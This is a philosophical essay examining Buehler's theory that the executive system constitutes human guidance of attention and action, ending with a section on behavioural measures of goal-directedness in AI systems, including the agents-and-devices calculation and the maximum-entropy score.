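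The other reason is that parts of the goal-driven system can interfere with the current goal. After many searches for green diamonds, people find them faster. This effect, called priming, outlasts the goal, so green diamonds still attract their attention when they start looking for a red circle. Objects that people have learned to associate with a reward can attract their attention weeks later, without their knowing it. Even holding something in mind for another purpose can interfere. *Explicating agency* describes experiments in which people memorised a red square for a later test and searched for a tilted line in the meantime. A red shape around one of the other lines slowed them down, even when they knew it was a distraction.

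Both systems can help or hinder a search, so knowing which one produced a shift isn't enough to tell us whether the person guided it. On Buehler's view, we also need to know whether something was adjusting both systems' influence to suit the person's goal.

### One search for a robin

Suppose the birder is eating a sandwich when she hears a robin. Switching ends the task of eating and begins the search for the bird. It puts a rough image of the robin, thrush-shaped with a red breast, into working memory, and activates her control of her eyes and her memories of where robins perch. Maintenance keeps the image active so that her visual system can compare it with what is in the tree.

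She was thinking about a yellow warbler earlier, and its image is still in her working memory too, so yellow things attract her attention. The table shows how this could send her attention to the wrong place. The scores are invented, and the priority of each location is the sum of its three scores. The brain's calculation is surely more complicated.

| Location | Like a robin | Stands out | Like a warbler | Priority | Priority if the robin scores count double | Priority if the warbler scores count half |
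|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Yellow flower | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Sunlit leaf | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Without executive control, her attention goes to the flower. Resource allocation can correct this by strengthening the image of the robin (sixth column), and inhibition can do so by weakening the influence of the warbler (last column). Either way, the robin then has the highest priority. If the robin were the only red thing in that part of the tree, its colour would make it stand out more. This would help the search, so there would be no reason to suppress the colour's influence.

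Both adjustments are compensation. Inhibition also compensates when it suppresses her urge to get a drink of water, and switching compensates when she gives up on the treetops and tries the lower branches.

The same functions produce coordination. Switching brings her eyes, memory and posture into the same task. Allocation then strengthens the processes that serve the task, and inhibition weakens those that don't.

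Executive control produces integration in two ways. It regulates how much her senses and memories each affect the map, and it also relies on several sources of information itself. For example, whether inhibition suppresses the flower can depend on what she is looking for, where her attention is now, and whether yellow things have misled her before.

Buehler doesn't match maintenance to compensation or integration in this way. Maintenance keeps the goal available, and without a goal the other adjustments would have no direction.

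This account also explains why the marks overlap so much in people. Suppressing the flower is compensation, but it also limits which information reaches the map and keeps her eyes on the task.

### Parts of a capacity

Buehler claims that the executive functions are components of the capacity to guide attention, rather than processes that merely accompany guided shifts of attention, as a heartbeat does. He relies on an account of explanation from the philosophers Carl Craver and Daniel Weiskopf, on which we explain a capacity by breaking it down into components whose organised interaction produces it. To count as real, components must be robust and must contribute to what they are supposed to explain.

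A component is robust if it has a stable set of properties and researchers can detect it by several independent methods. *Explicating agency* gives figures for such properties of the executive functions. Working memory holds about four items, and each takes 20 to 100 milliseconds to encode. Preparing to search for something takes 200 to 500 milliseconds if the person has seen a picture of it, and up to a second if she has only read a description. Inhibition takes 500 to 750 milliseconds to establish full control. Behavioural tests, brain recordings and computer models all provide evidence of these functions.

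Inhibition is too slow to fully block a flash that comes without warning. A flash can attract attention within 120 milliseconds, and inhibition takes at least four times as long to reach full strength. It therefore has to start before the flash or help attention recover afterwards. Similarly, in the Lyon pointing experiments, people told to stop sometimes followed the moving dot because a fast correction occurred before they could stop.

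### Disturbing the search and disturbing its parts

Buehler uses Craver's test of mutual manipulability to show that the components contribute to the capacity. Under this test, changing how the whole capacity is exercised should change what a component does, and interfering with the component should change how the capacity works.

Some of the evidence for the first half comes from brain potentials, small voltages that researchers record from the scalp and average over many trials. In 2011 Nancy Carlisle and colleagues showed people the object they were about to search for and recorded a voltage called contralateral delay activity. Earlier work had linked this voltage to visual working memory, partly because it increases with the number of items a person holds in mind, up to that person's limit. The voltage appeared after people saw the target and before they searched, so preparing to search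 had put the target into working memory.

Carlisle and colleagues also found that this activity shrank when the target stayed the same across several searches, apparently because long-term memory was taking over. This is consistent with Buehler's claim that a guided process need not involve every executive function. But a practised search may depend less on working memory than his description of the birder suggests.

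*Explicating agency* cites a 2011 experiment on inhibition by Risa Sawaki and Steven Luck. While participants kept a coloured object in mind, two irrelevant circles appeared briefly, one in the same colour. The matching circle produced a voltage that researchers associate with suppression. The participants weren't searching for anything at the time, but later studies found the same voltage in response to distractors during searches.

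The second half of the test requires interfering with a component:

- Working memory and resource allocation: in experiments by Suk Won Han and Min-Shik Kim, people did something demanding during a search, such as counting backwards. They found the target more slowly and made more mistakes.
- Switching: Timothy Vickery and colleagues varied how long people had to prepare for a search, from 200 to 1,000 milliseconds. Those with too little time were slower and less accurate.
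- Resource allocation: Christian Olivers and Martin Eimer had people remember a colour for one task and search for a tilted line in another. When people couldn't predict which task would come next, they had to keep both ready. A distractor in the remembered colour then slowed the search by 65 milliseconds instead of 30, and people made 1.5% more errors.

A person who searches slowly because she is counting backwards is still guiding her search. Counting backwards would also interfere with many other activities, such as following a recipe, so the slowing alone is weak evidence that executive functions are components of the capacity for guidance in particular. Stronger evidence is that distractors attract people more when their working memory is full. If counting merely slowed everything down, it should weaken the pull of the distractors along with the pull of the goal. Instead, the distractors'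 pull grows relative to the goal's, which makes sense if counting uses up resources that would otherwise have limited it.

Damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, would also disrupt a search. Buehler denies that this makes the area a component of the capacity to guide, because the damage would also affect much of passive seeing, and because someone who remembers where the robin was can direct her attention there without using her eyes. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the argument needs more than mutual manipulability. It also needs evidence that executive regulation is present in guided shifts and absent from passive ones.

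The philosopher Zachary Irving disputes that evidence, arguing that skilled people can guide their attention without executive control, as when a fisher's eyes go effortlessly to the reeds and ripples that show where the fish are. In *Explicating agency*, Buehler replies that the fisher is carrying out a visual search, which the executive system regulates. He adds that the brain studies Irving cites are about mind-wandering and don't mention skill. That objection holds if he describes the studies accurately. But calling the fisher's activity a visual search doesn't settle the dispute, because Irving denies that all such searches need executive control. Carlisle and colleagues' finding about repeated targets gives Irving some support, at least about working memory. To settle the dispute, someone would have to occupy skilled fishers' working memory with another task and see whether distractors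 attracted them more.

### What "actual constitution" means

Buehler says that the executive system "actually constitutes" the capacity to guide attention. He means that the interaction of the executive functions explains how actual human beings guide their attention. He doesn't claim that every possible agent needs an executive system, or that having one is enough for guidance.

Buehler's account explains how the executive system guides human action, and it leaves open whether other systems can provide guidance too. If a spider steers its walking in some other way, that doesn't contradict the account. We therefore can't conclude that an animal or a machine lacks guidance just because it has nothing like a human executive system.

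Buehler criticises causal theories of action for not explaining why one feedback mechanism amounts to a person's guidance when the one in a thermostat does not. The same question arises about the executive system in his own account, and *Explicating agency* answers that it is "a brute empirical fact", which experiments can establish, that this system's control amounts to guidance. This will disappoint a philosopher who wants to know what guidance is in general. Buehler accepts that his account doesn't give the essence of agency, but he thinks a well-understood real case may be a better starting point than further imaginary ones. He gives separate reasons for thinking that the guidance is the birder's own and not just that of a system inside her.

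### Changing the whole without changing its parts

The philosophers Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raised a deeper problem for mutual manipulability in 2016. Craver had borrowed the idea of an ideal intervention from theories of causation. Such an intervention tests whether X affects Y by changing X in a way that could affect Y only through X. For example, researchers testing whether a drug lowers blood pressure shouldn't also tell the patients to rest.

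Baumgartner and Gebharter pointed out that nobody can do this with a whole and its own parts. Suppose an experimenter wants to change the birder's search and see whether her working memory changes as a result. If holding the robin in mind is part of searching, then whatever starts the search also changes her working memory directly. The better a component fits Buehler's description, the harder it is to carry out the first half of the test as Craver defined it. They suggested treating this problem as evidence. If every attempt to change the search also changes working memory, the best explanation may be that holding the robin in mind is part of searching.

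In a 2021 reply, Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich treat a component as something on the causal path between what starts an activity and what the activity produces. Carlisle and colleagues intervened on the picture of the target, which came before the search and was not part of it. The picture changed what was in working memory, and other experiments show that interfering with working memory changes how quickly people find the target. Both are ordinary causal claims, and neither requires changing a whole without changing its parts.

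This lets the experiments still count as evidence, but it makes the visual cortex harder to exclude. The visual cortex also lies between the picture of the target and the person's finding it, so on the revised account it seems to be a component of visual search. Buehler could reply that he is explaining guidance, meaning what distinguishes a guided shift of attention from a passive one, and that the visual cortex is at work in both. That seems to be his best option, though it makes the argument depend even more on the comparison between guided and passive shifts.

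### Is inhibition a single thing?

Inhibition is the least well established of the four functions, because some of the early research grouped together abilities that may not belong together. *The Central Executive System* describes a study in which Friedman and Miyake distinguished three of them: holding back a habitual response, ignoring a current distraction, and ignoring information that is no longer relevant. The first two were closely related, but the third was unrelated to either. In Buehler's example of the birder, ignoring a flower that matches a warbler she was thinking about earlier seems to involve both the second and the third.

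Later studies have further weakened the case for inhibition as a separate ability. *The contribution of latent factors of executive functioning to mind wandering* notes that dozens of studies have tended to support the original three-factor model, but that several found no separate factor for inhibition. According to *Voir La Vie Sans Rose-Colored Glasses*, an article on bilingualism, Miyake and Friedman came to favour a model in which all nine tasks depend on one general executive ability, with extra contributions from updating and shifting but not from inhibition. *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, a systematic review covering 46 samples and 9,756 people, found that different models fitted at different ages. In 2018 Alodie Rey-Mermet and colleagues gave younger and older adults 11 tasks meant to measure inhibition, and found that performance on one poorly predicted performance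 on another.

Sambol, Suleyman and colleagues go further and suggest that the three factors may reflect procedural skills that similar tasks require. For example, if three tests of shifting all involve sorting things on a screen by alternating rules, people who are good at that kind of test will do well on all three. Researchers still use the three functions, as in *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions* (2026).

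These findings threaten Buehler's argument less than they might seem to, because they concern differences between people. A component that worked about equally well in everyone would produce hardly any correlations between tasks, however important it was, so weak correlations don't show that the component is missing. In Miyake and colleagues' data, conflicting words slowed every student's naming of ink colours, by between 50 and 315 milliseconds. Every student had to overcome the habit of reading, even though those who were good at this weren't reliably good at the other inhibition tasks.

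Still, Buehler requires a component to show up in independent tests. If ink-naming and looking away from a flash involve different processes, evidence from one doesn't independently confirm the other. Buehler could give up inhibition as a separate component and keep the executive system. Friedman and Miyake have suggested that the general ability is one of keeping a goal active and using it to bias other processes, which is close to what Miller and Cohen proposed. Suppressing the yellow flower might then be one effect of strengthening the robin. In the table above, doubling the weight of the robin scores put the robin first without changing the warbler scores.

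### Learning to ignore a distractor

Buehler relies on work suggesting that people can't help orienting to conspicuous distractors, even when they know they should ignore them. Later research by Nicholas Gaspelin, Carly Leonard and Steven Luck, published in 2015, found that people can sometimes avoid this. People searched for a particular shape while one of the other shapes stood out in colour. On some trials, letters flashed up on all the shapes and people reported as many as they could. They reported fewer letters from the conspicuous shape than from the ordinary distractors. Its location seems to have had a lower priority than those of the ordinary distractors, although its colour should have given it a higher one.

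This result helps Buehler's account in one respect, because people apparently suppressed the distractor without attending to it first. Inhibition is too slow to fully block a distractor that appears without warning, so his account requires that inhibition can start before the distractor attracts attention.

It is less clear that the executive system did the suppressing. In 2018 Benchi Wang and Jan Theeuwes made a conspicuous distractor appear more often in one place than in others. People became better at ignoring it there, though few noticed the pattern. They had no goal of ignoring that place in particular, and they would have been slower to find a target there. This looks more like priming than like a regulator adjusting the map to suit the person's goal, and Buehler counts priming among the things that can interfere with guidance.

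So the birder's calm in front of a yellow flower may have more than one explanation. She may be suppressing her response to it because she is looking for a robin, or she may have walked past so many yellow flowers that they no longer attract her. The experimenter could tell which by asking her to look for a warbler. If yellow things immediately attract her again, her goal was probably controlling their influence. If they don't, she had probably learned to ignore them.

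### A little agent inside the agent

Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Alan Allport doubted that an executive system could explain anything. If we say that a person controls her attention because an executive inside her controls it, we still have to explain how the executive does it. Philosophers call such an inner controller a homunculus, or little man. The table above is open to this objection, because something had to double the weight of the robin scores rather than the warbler scores. Dennett said the problem isn't solved until someone breaks the executive down into parts that work without supervision.

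Allport also argued that no single region of the brain carries out executive control. Buehler agrees that the activity is widespread, but thinks much of it comes from the prefrontal cortex influencing other areas, as the cooling experiments suggest. He adds that psychologists can explain something before anyone finds the mechanism for it in the brain, as they often have in the study of vision.

*The Central Executive System* gives two replies to the objection that the executive system is a little agent inside the person. The first is that the executive system can't do what the person does. The woman on Hollywood Boulevard adds the two numbers, but no part of her executive system can add. The system only keeps the numbers available and suppresses distraction from the neon signs. The second reply is that the explanation would be useful even if the whole person performed these functions. Suppose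 she gets the sum wrong while remembering a string of letters with loud music playing. We can explain that remembering the letters used up resources she needed to ignore the music, which is more informative than saying that she failed to use her ability to add.

The second reply shows that executive functions are worth studying, but it doesn't meet Dennett's demand. Meeting it depends on how far researchers have broken each function down, and they have made the most progress with switching. *Explicating agency* describes models by Etienne Koechlin and colleagues in which one brain network estimates how reliable the current approach to a task is, another estimates how reliable the alternatives are, and the two together determine when to switch. A birder whose brain worked like this could stop looking in the treetops without anything inside her understanding birds, because comparing two estimates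 doesn't require an agent.

Maintenance also seems possible to explain, since a network of cells can keep a pattern active without interpreting it. Resource allocation is harder to explain, because Buehler says that some mechanism determines where the resources go but doesn't describe how it selects the processes that will help. Dennett's objection still applies to resource allocation until someone can explain how the boost reaches the image of the robin and not that of the warbler.

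## Deciding whether the guidance belongs to the whole agent

Even a complete account of how the executive system works wouldn't settle whether the birder guides her search or something inside her does. When she stands up, her blood pressure drops. Sensors in her neck and chest detect this, her heart speeds up and her blood vessels narrow. This process compensates for a disturbance, coordinates several organs and uses more than one source of information. It would do well on many tests for guidance, even though she isn't the one doing it.

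### Intentions that cause the wrong thing

Donald Davidson gave one of the best arguments for the causal theory of action, on which an intention makes a movement an action by causing it. Suppose the barista has two reasons to reach for the large mug. A customer has ordered one, and the reach will show a colleague his new tattoo. He could have both reasons and act on only one. A causal theorist can say that he acted on the reason that caused the reach, and it's hard to see what else could make it the one he acted on.

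But an intention can also accidentally bring about what the agent intended. *Joint Guidance* (Mattei 2025) retells Roderick Chisholm's example of a man who intends to murder his uncle. The thought unnerves him so much that he drives too fast and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. One can reply that the driving was still an action and only its consequence was accidental. That reply doesn't work for Frankfurt's example of a man at a party who intends to spill his drink as a signal to start a robbery. He is so anxious that his hand trembles and the drink spills.

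John Bishop's solution is to require that behaviour be sensitive to intention, so that if the agent had intended something different, the behaviour would have differed to match. If the man at the party had intended to spill only a few drops, his hand would have shaken just as much, so the spill fails this test. Alfred Mele and others add that the intention must sustain the behaviour until it is finished. A pianist's intention feeds instructions to her motor system, and a feedback mechanism compares what her hands are doing with what she intends. This account is only a sketch, but *Agential capacities* counts it as an advantage that neuroscientists could fill in the details.

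Buehler's objection still applies, since this doesn't explain why the mechanism's steering is the pianist's own. Bishop considers cases in which the feedback passes through another person's brain. For example, a surgeon might read the intentions of a pianist whose hands are paralysed on a screen, and move her fingers by remote control, correcting them when they stray. The fingers do what the pianist intends, and would have moved differently if she had intended something else, but much of the guidance seems to be the surgeon's. If a computer chip made the same corrections instead, it would be more natural to say that the pianist was playing. Sensitivity and feedback can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both cases. Bishop requires the mechanism to be connected to the agent's "central" states, but Buehler objects that he doesn't say what makes a state central.

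David Velleman, who is sympathetic to the causal theory, raised a more general worry about it. If mental events cause other events, and those cause a movement, the person "serves merely as the arena for these events". He proposed that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the agent's part. *Explicating agency* rejects this proposal because such a desire is too sophisticated for much of what people do. Frankfurt's objection also applies, since the proposal only adds one more cause at the start of the action.

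### Powers that belong to the agent

Primitivists avoid Velleman's worry by starting with the agent. Maria Alvarez, John Hyman, Jennifer Hornsby and Helen Steward hold that acting is exercising a power, such as the power to walk, and that this power belongs to the person, not to a state inside her. If the pianist exercises her power to play, there is no further question about whose playing it is. Deviant chains aren't a problem either, because a man whose hand trembles isn't exercising a power to pour.

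Buehler objects that this explains very little. Primitivists don't tell us whether there is one general power to act or many specific ones, or what evidence would show that someone has one. Suppose a judge wants to know whether the man at the party spilled the drink himself. It doesn't help to tell the judge that the man did so if he exercised his power to spill it, because the judge can't tell whether he exercised that power without already knowing whether he spilled the drink himself. Primitivists also don't explain how these powers relate to the perceptual and motor processes that psychologists study, and Hornsby denies that the two can be fitted together.

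A primitivist might reply that looking for a person among her parts is a mistake, like looking for checkmate in the chemistry of the chess pieces. That may be right about what a person is, but to judge a hard case, such as a hand that seems to act on its own, we need to know which facts about the brain matter. Buehler agrees with primitivists that people have a basic capacity to guide. He adds that in human beings the executive system constitutes this capacity, and he leaves open whether agents reduce to their parts.

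### Two marks of the whole agent

Buehler argues that the executive system's guidance is the person's own, using two marks of states and events that belong to a whole individual.

One sign that guidance belongs to the whole agent is central integration, which means that a state influences the person's beliefs, desires and intentions and is influenced by them. Those states are central because the person can usually report them, reason with them and use them to control what she does. Stephen Stich distinguished beliefs from states that help produce beliefs but are largely cut off from reasoning. Jerry Fodor described mental modules, which work quickly and automatically and take little account of what the person knows. When a birder looks for a robin, her visual system calculates where the edges of a leaf are in this way. She can't report the calculation, and nothing she believes about robins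 changes it. Her search, however, depends on her beliefs and can change them. If a friend tells her there is a robin in the hawthorn, she looks there, and if she doesn't find one, she may trust the friend less.

But influence in both directions isn't enough to show that the guidance belongs to the whole agent. A hiker's heart beats faster when she thinks a bear is nearby, and she may notice it pounding and conclude that she is frightened. Buehler allows for both rational and more primitive kinds of influence, but the rational kind is much better evidence. The friend's remark gives the birder a reason to search the hawthorn, while the hiker's belief about the bear raises her pulse without giving her a reason to raise it.

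The same distinction matters for a worry that Adina Roskies raises about self-control. If a decision is only a competition between signals in the brain, there seems to be no self to do the controlling. *The skill of self-control* replies that these processes can be the agent's because they are sensitive to her commitments, and so to the reasoning behind those commitments. This reply works only if the processes are sensitive to reasons, since a pulse can also be sensitive to a commitment to run up a hill.

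The other mark is coordination across the whole individual. When someone walks down the street, her posture fits the movements of her legs and head, but when a doctor taps her knee, only the leg jumps. Tyler Burge describes action as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism", and Hyman has a similar idea. But a startled person also moves many parts of her body together, blinking, hunching her shoulders and bending her knees, and she isn't guiding any of it. Buehler admits that he has no general account of the right kind of coordination, but he suggests that coordination qualifies if it extends across more or less all of the individual's parts and serves her goals. This would exclude being startled.

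Neither mark shows that a person is active. Perceptions and emotions also belong to the whole person, and someone can be sad without doing anything. To judge that a person is active, we therefore need to find these marks in a process that also shows the marks of guidance.

According to Buehler, the executive system produces both marks of guidance, integration and coordination. It chooses what to search for in light of the birder's intentions. It can give more weight to her belief that the robin is in the hawthorn, and suppress her response to a shiny wrapper because she believes it is litter. This integrates the search with her central states. The executive system also coordinates her eyes, posture and memory, and Buehler says that no other known psychological structure coordinates so many of a person's parts in light of her own goals. The blood pressure reflex, by contrast, regulates only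 her circulation and doesn't respond to her reasons.

Psychologists describe the executive system as organising other systems for the *person's* tasks, but Buehler argues that this doesn't make the account circular, because they identify the system's functions by experiment, without first deciding what the person is guiding. The account also helps with the earlier examples. The man at the party isn't guiding the spill, because his executive system isn't adjusting the tremor to produce it. The chip that moves the pianist's fingers functions as a motor system, but the surgeon adds a second executive system, which could start using her fingers for his own purposes. The account doesn't solve the problem of deviant chains in general, since Buehler offers no sufficient conditions for action.

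Philosophers also recognise a third mark of whole-agent states, phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be in them. Buehler mentions it only in a footnote, because he doesn't think that what a system does, including its executive functions, can explain consciousness. Someone who thinks guidance must be conscious to be the agent's own could accept his account of the other two marks and still find it incomplete.

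### Hyman's view and the trouble with mental arithmetic

Hyman's theory of human action requires less. For him, to act is to cause a change, so cyanide acts when it poisons someone. An action belongs to a human being as a whole when it results from her cognitive and motor systems working together. Hyman compares this to the way a university awards degrees. No lecturer or exam board has the power to award them alone, and the university exercises that power through their combined work. His view easily covers things people do without intending to, such as ducking, talking in their sleep or crying out in pain.

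Hyman's view has more trouble with things people do in their heads. Bianchi argues that someone can do a complicated calculation, or infer that a theory of justice is false, without any apparent contribution from the motor system. Hyman could reply that thinking involves the motor system more than it seems to. When people imagine speaking, for example, their speech muscles contract slightly. Bianchi answers that this activity may be a by-product of the thinking. He adds that people with apraxia, a disorder of planning movements, don't necessarily have trouble with concepts, and that no particular movement corresponds to an idea like justice. These points don't prove that anyone ever thinks without the motor system, but Hyman's view requires it to be involved every time, and the evidence falls well short of showing that.

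Without the motor system, Hyman's theory would count too many things as actions. For example, when someone's remark makes you sad, your cognitive system has to interpret the remark, but becoming sad isn't something you do. Bianchi therefore proposes that an action belongs to the whole person when it results from the executive system's integration of other systems. Mental arithmetic, such as the sum on Hollywood Boulevard, qualifies, but a knee reflex doesn't.

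Requiring only that a process "results from" the executive system's activity is too weak. When people kept a red square in mind while searching for something else, the executive system's maintenance of that memory helped red distractors interfere with the search, but people weren't guiding their attention toward the distractors. Bianchi needs Buehler's stronger requirement that the executive system regulate the process for the sake of the person's goal.

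Bianchi's account also makes Hyman's easy cases harder. Bianchi says that a boxer who ducks keeps his opponent in working memory and suppresses the reflex to close his eyes. That is plausible in a boxing match, but less so for someone who ducks under a ball she didn't expect, because inhibition is so slow to take full effect. He also says that executive control is involved in expressing emotion, for example by suppressing unwanted thoughts. But people often laugh while trying as hard as they can not to, and executive control seems to be failing when they do. This may not be a serious problem for his account, because we do say that people "couldn't help" laughing, and it is unclear how much of such laughter they are guiding.

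### Practised skills

Sebastian Watzl raised a more serious problem in a comment on Buehler's conference paper. Psychologists usually think that executive control is needed for actions that have not become routine. But a pianist might play a piece for the thousandth time while planning dinner. If guidance requires executive control at that moment, she may not be guiding her playing. If it requires only that she be ready to intervene, like Frankfurt's coasting driver, then she can guide her playing without executive control operating.

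Buehler offers four possible replies:

- The executive system may still do a little, such as starting a walk and coordinating it with the walker's thoughts.
- It may be available without being used.
- The person may have needed it to learn the action but not to perform it.
- Some quick reactions may be actions that nobody guides, and his account doesn't cover them.

He prefers the first three but doesn't choose between them.

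If being available to executive control were enough for guidance, too many processes would qualify. You can hold your breath whenever you like, so your breathing is available to executive control, but Bianchi doesn't count passive breathing as something the whole person does. It would help to require also that the executive system started the process for the sake of a goal. The driver set off down the hill to get somewhere, and the pianist sat down to play, but nobody started breathing for a purpose. Asking whether the process was learned is a worse test, because people who have learned to drive sometimes press a brake pedal that isn't there when they are passengers, and it isn't obvious that they are guiding their feet.

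Watzl had noted that well-practised activities are often hard to change. Another commenter defended the first two replies by pointing out that a pianist can still change the tempo of a piece she knows well, and that a runner on a familiar path can avoid a new puddle. An experimenter could test whether the executive system is active throughout by having the pianist count backwards while she plays and occasionally signalling her to slow down. If the counting disrupted even steady playing, the executive system was probably contributing all along. If she played normally but couldn't respond to the signal, it was more likely on standby. Bianchi cites work suggesting that skilled action combines automatic and executive processes, with executive control increasingly devoted to strategy.

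Skill also raises the question of whose guidance it is when the motor system handles the details. *Skilled guidance* reports Joshua Shepherd's worry that a skilled person may contain something like two centres of agency, unless we can explain why they cooperate instead of competing for control. Buehler's account suggests that the motor system's corrections are the pianist's own if they serve a goal that her executive system has set and can change. The unwanted corrections in the Lyon pointing experiments didn't serve such a goal, so people were right to regard them as mistakes.

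### Acting together

The guidance of a joint action may not belong to any single agent. Mattei describes two rock climbers who are roped together and have agreed to lean back and descend on the count of three. At "three" they both faint from anxiety, slump into the right position and descend in perfect time. Their shared intention caused the descent they intended, but they didn't control it. Mattei concludes that joint action requires joint guidance.

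One objection is that each climber lost control of their own body. If we required each person's contribution to be an action, we wouldn't need a special kind of guidance for pairs. Mattei replies that no existing theory includes this requirement, and that someone may take part in a joint action without a personal intention to do so. The first reply is only a reason to improve the theories. The second doesn't show that someone can take part without acting, since a person may act without a personal intention.

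A better example for Mattei would be two climbers who stay awake and control their own ropes perfectly but pay no attention to each other. If they happen to descend in time with each other, nobody has guided their joint descent, even though each climber has guided their own. He quotes John Michael and Elisabeth Pacherie's point that people acting together must also coordinate with each other. For example, Alice should slow down if Bob slips.

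Mattei thinks the capacity for joint guidance consists of each person representing the other's part of the task as well as their own, and both having a sense of commitment to each other. Both of these exist in the individuals, so he doesn't need to suppose that Alice and Bob form a group with a mind of its own. A joint activity can therefore be coordinated, and compensate for interference, without belonging to a single agent. Someone who saw only the ropes moving might mistake the pair for one agent.

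### Whether every agent has a centre

Burge calls the agency of simple creatures "primitive agency." A jumping spider guides its legs when it walks toward prey, but not when they contract because it has touched something toxic. This contrast in spiders is a problem for theories of agency based on intention. Buehler thinks a theory of agency should explain the contrast across species, and should also explain when guidance belongs to the whole creature.

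His own account of human beings may not apply to spiders either. According to Bianchi, there is good evidence that some birds and crocodilians have something that works like an executive system. Nobody knows whether spiders do. Ciliates (single-celled organisms covered in tiny hairs) and jellyfish may have no psychology at all.

Buehler therefore conjectures that all agents have a central structure, which integrates and coordinates the activity of their subsystems. When this structure controls a process, that control is at least part of what makes the guidance the creature's own. The structure could be an executive system in a monkey and something quite different in a spider. It need not be psychological, and he suggests that even a ciliate's membrane might count.

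He gives three reasons. A quick survey of known agents suggests that they all have such a structure. Evolution would probably favour one in any creature that has to use several kinds of information to choose between several kinds of behaviour. And a central structure would explain the unity that an agent needs, because the same structure would coordinate different abilities in each of the agent's actions.

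The evolutionary argument shows that coordination is useful, but not that it has to come from a centre. Watzl makes a similar point about molecules. A molecule's structure belongs to the whole molecule because it consists of relations between the atoms, and no central atom has to arrange the others. Perhaps guidance likewise belongs to the whole creature whenever enough of its parts work together toward its goal. Buehler replies that a person's metabolism also integrates and coordinates her parts, but doesn't produce the right kind of whole.

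That is a good objection to treating integration alone as enough. But it is also a problem for the conjecture, because metabolism seems to fit Buehler's description of a central structure. He needs a narrower description that excludes metabolism and still includes whatever guides a ciliate. If a membrane that surrounds the whole cell can be its centre, it's hard to think of an organism without a centre, and then no discovery could count against the conjecture.

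Suppose instead that a structure is central only if it draws on information from many parts of the creature, influences many of its activities, and is needed for them to fit together. The conjecture would then be false if some creature guided its behaviour without such a structure. Jellyfish, which have no brain, are a possible test case. An experimenter could disable different parts of a jellyfish's nervous system while it was feeding or avoiding an obstacle. If the remaining parts still adjusted to one another whichever part was disabled, the jellyfish would be a good candidate for an agent without a centre. Buehler could deny that it was guiding its behaviour, but he would need a reason other than its lack of a centre.

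Groups may provide another counterexample. Bianchi says that an anarchist commune might act as a group without any part coordinating the others, and that if it is a genuine agent, it needs a different explanation from a university or a person. Buehler's conjecture is about individuals, so he could set communes aside. That reply would be less convincing if the parts of some animals turned out to cooperate in the same way.

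## Scoring the goal-directedness of AI systems from their behaviour

Giving an AI system a task and recording what it does is much easier than finding out whether anything inside it works like a person's executive system. Several research groups have therefore tried to score goal-directedness from behaviour alone. They count a system as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict what it does by supposing that it is pursuing a goal.

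### From the intentional stance to a calculation

The approach goes back to Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its designer meant it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we ask what it believes and wants, and expect it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. The intentional stance can work even when we know very little else. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out that he could predict that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would win without being able to predict how he would play.

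Shah also thinks it is too easy to find a goal that fits. Researchers often describe a goal as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. If a robot only twitches, we can write a utility function that assigns 1 to that series of twitches and 0 to everything else, and the robot maximises it. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, a survey of the idea in AI safety, replies, drawing on Dennett, that the intentional explanation has to be better than the mechanical one. A utility function for the twitches is as complicated as a list of the twitches, so we gain nothing by supposing that the robot wants to twitch that way.

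Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a system as a device by predicting its outputs directly from its inputs, and as an agent by predicting them from a goal. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, contains a network that is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is shorter than the huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers needed to describe it as a device.

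The calculation starts with even odds and uses the probability of the observed behaviour under each description, averaged over many possible devices and many possible goals:

P(agent) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle moved in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 250 million to one in favour of describing it as a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one in favour of describing it as an agent.

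The result can depend heavily on which possibilities the observer considers. On another path, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then change its mind. The calculation favoured the agent description by hundreds of trillions to one if it allowed agents to switch goals, but favoured the device description by about a trillion to one if it didn't. It also classed a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but the only goals it considered were the four balloons, so it couldn't have found a desire to stay near walls.

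### The maximum-entropy measure

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a continuous score instead of a choice between two categories. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. It observes where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. To score the mouse, an evaluator does four things:

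1. Pick out the decision (which way it moves) and a candidate goal (a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it).
2. For every possible level of success, work out the most random behaviour that achieves it. Randomness here is entropy, and maximising it avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does.
3. Find which of these behaviours best predicts what the mouse does.
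4. Subtract how well blind guessing would have predicted it.

In symbols, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log qβ(D | O) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here D is a decision, O is what the system observes before making it, n is the number of options, and the sum runs over all the decisions. qβ is the predicted behaviour, and β measures how strongly it favours better options. For a single decision, qβ gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility).

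Suppose the mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The prediction fits best when it also gives that move a probability of 0.8. This requires e^β to be four times e^−β, so β is log 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Blind guessing gives log 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19.

| Mouse | Moves toward the cheese | Score |
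|---|---|---|
| Always gets it | 100% | 0.69 |
| Usually gets it | 80% | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 |
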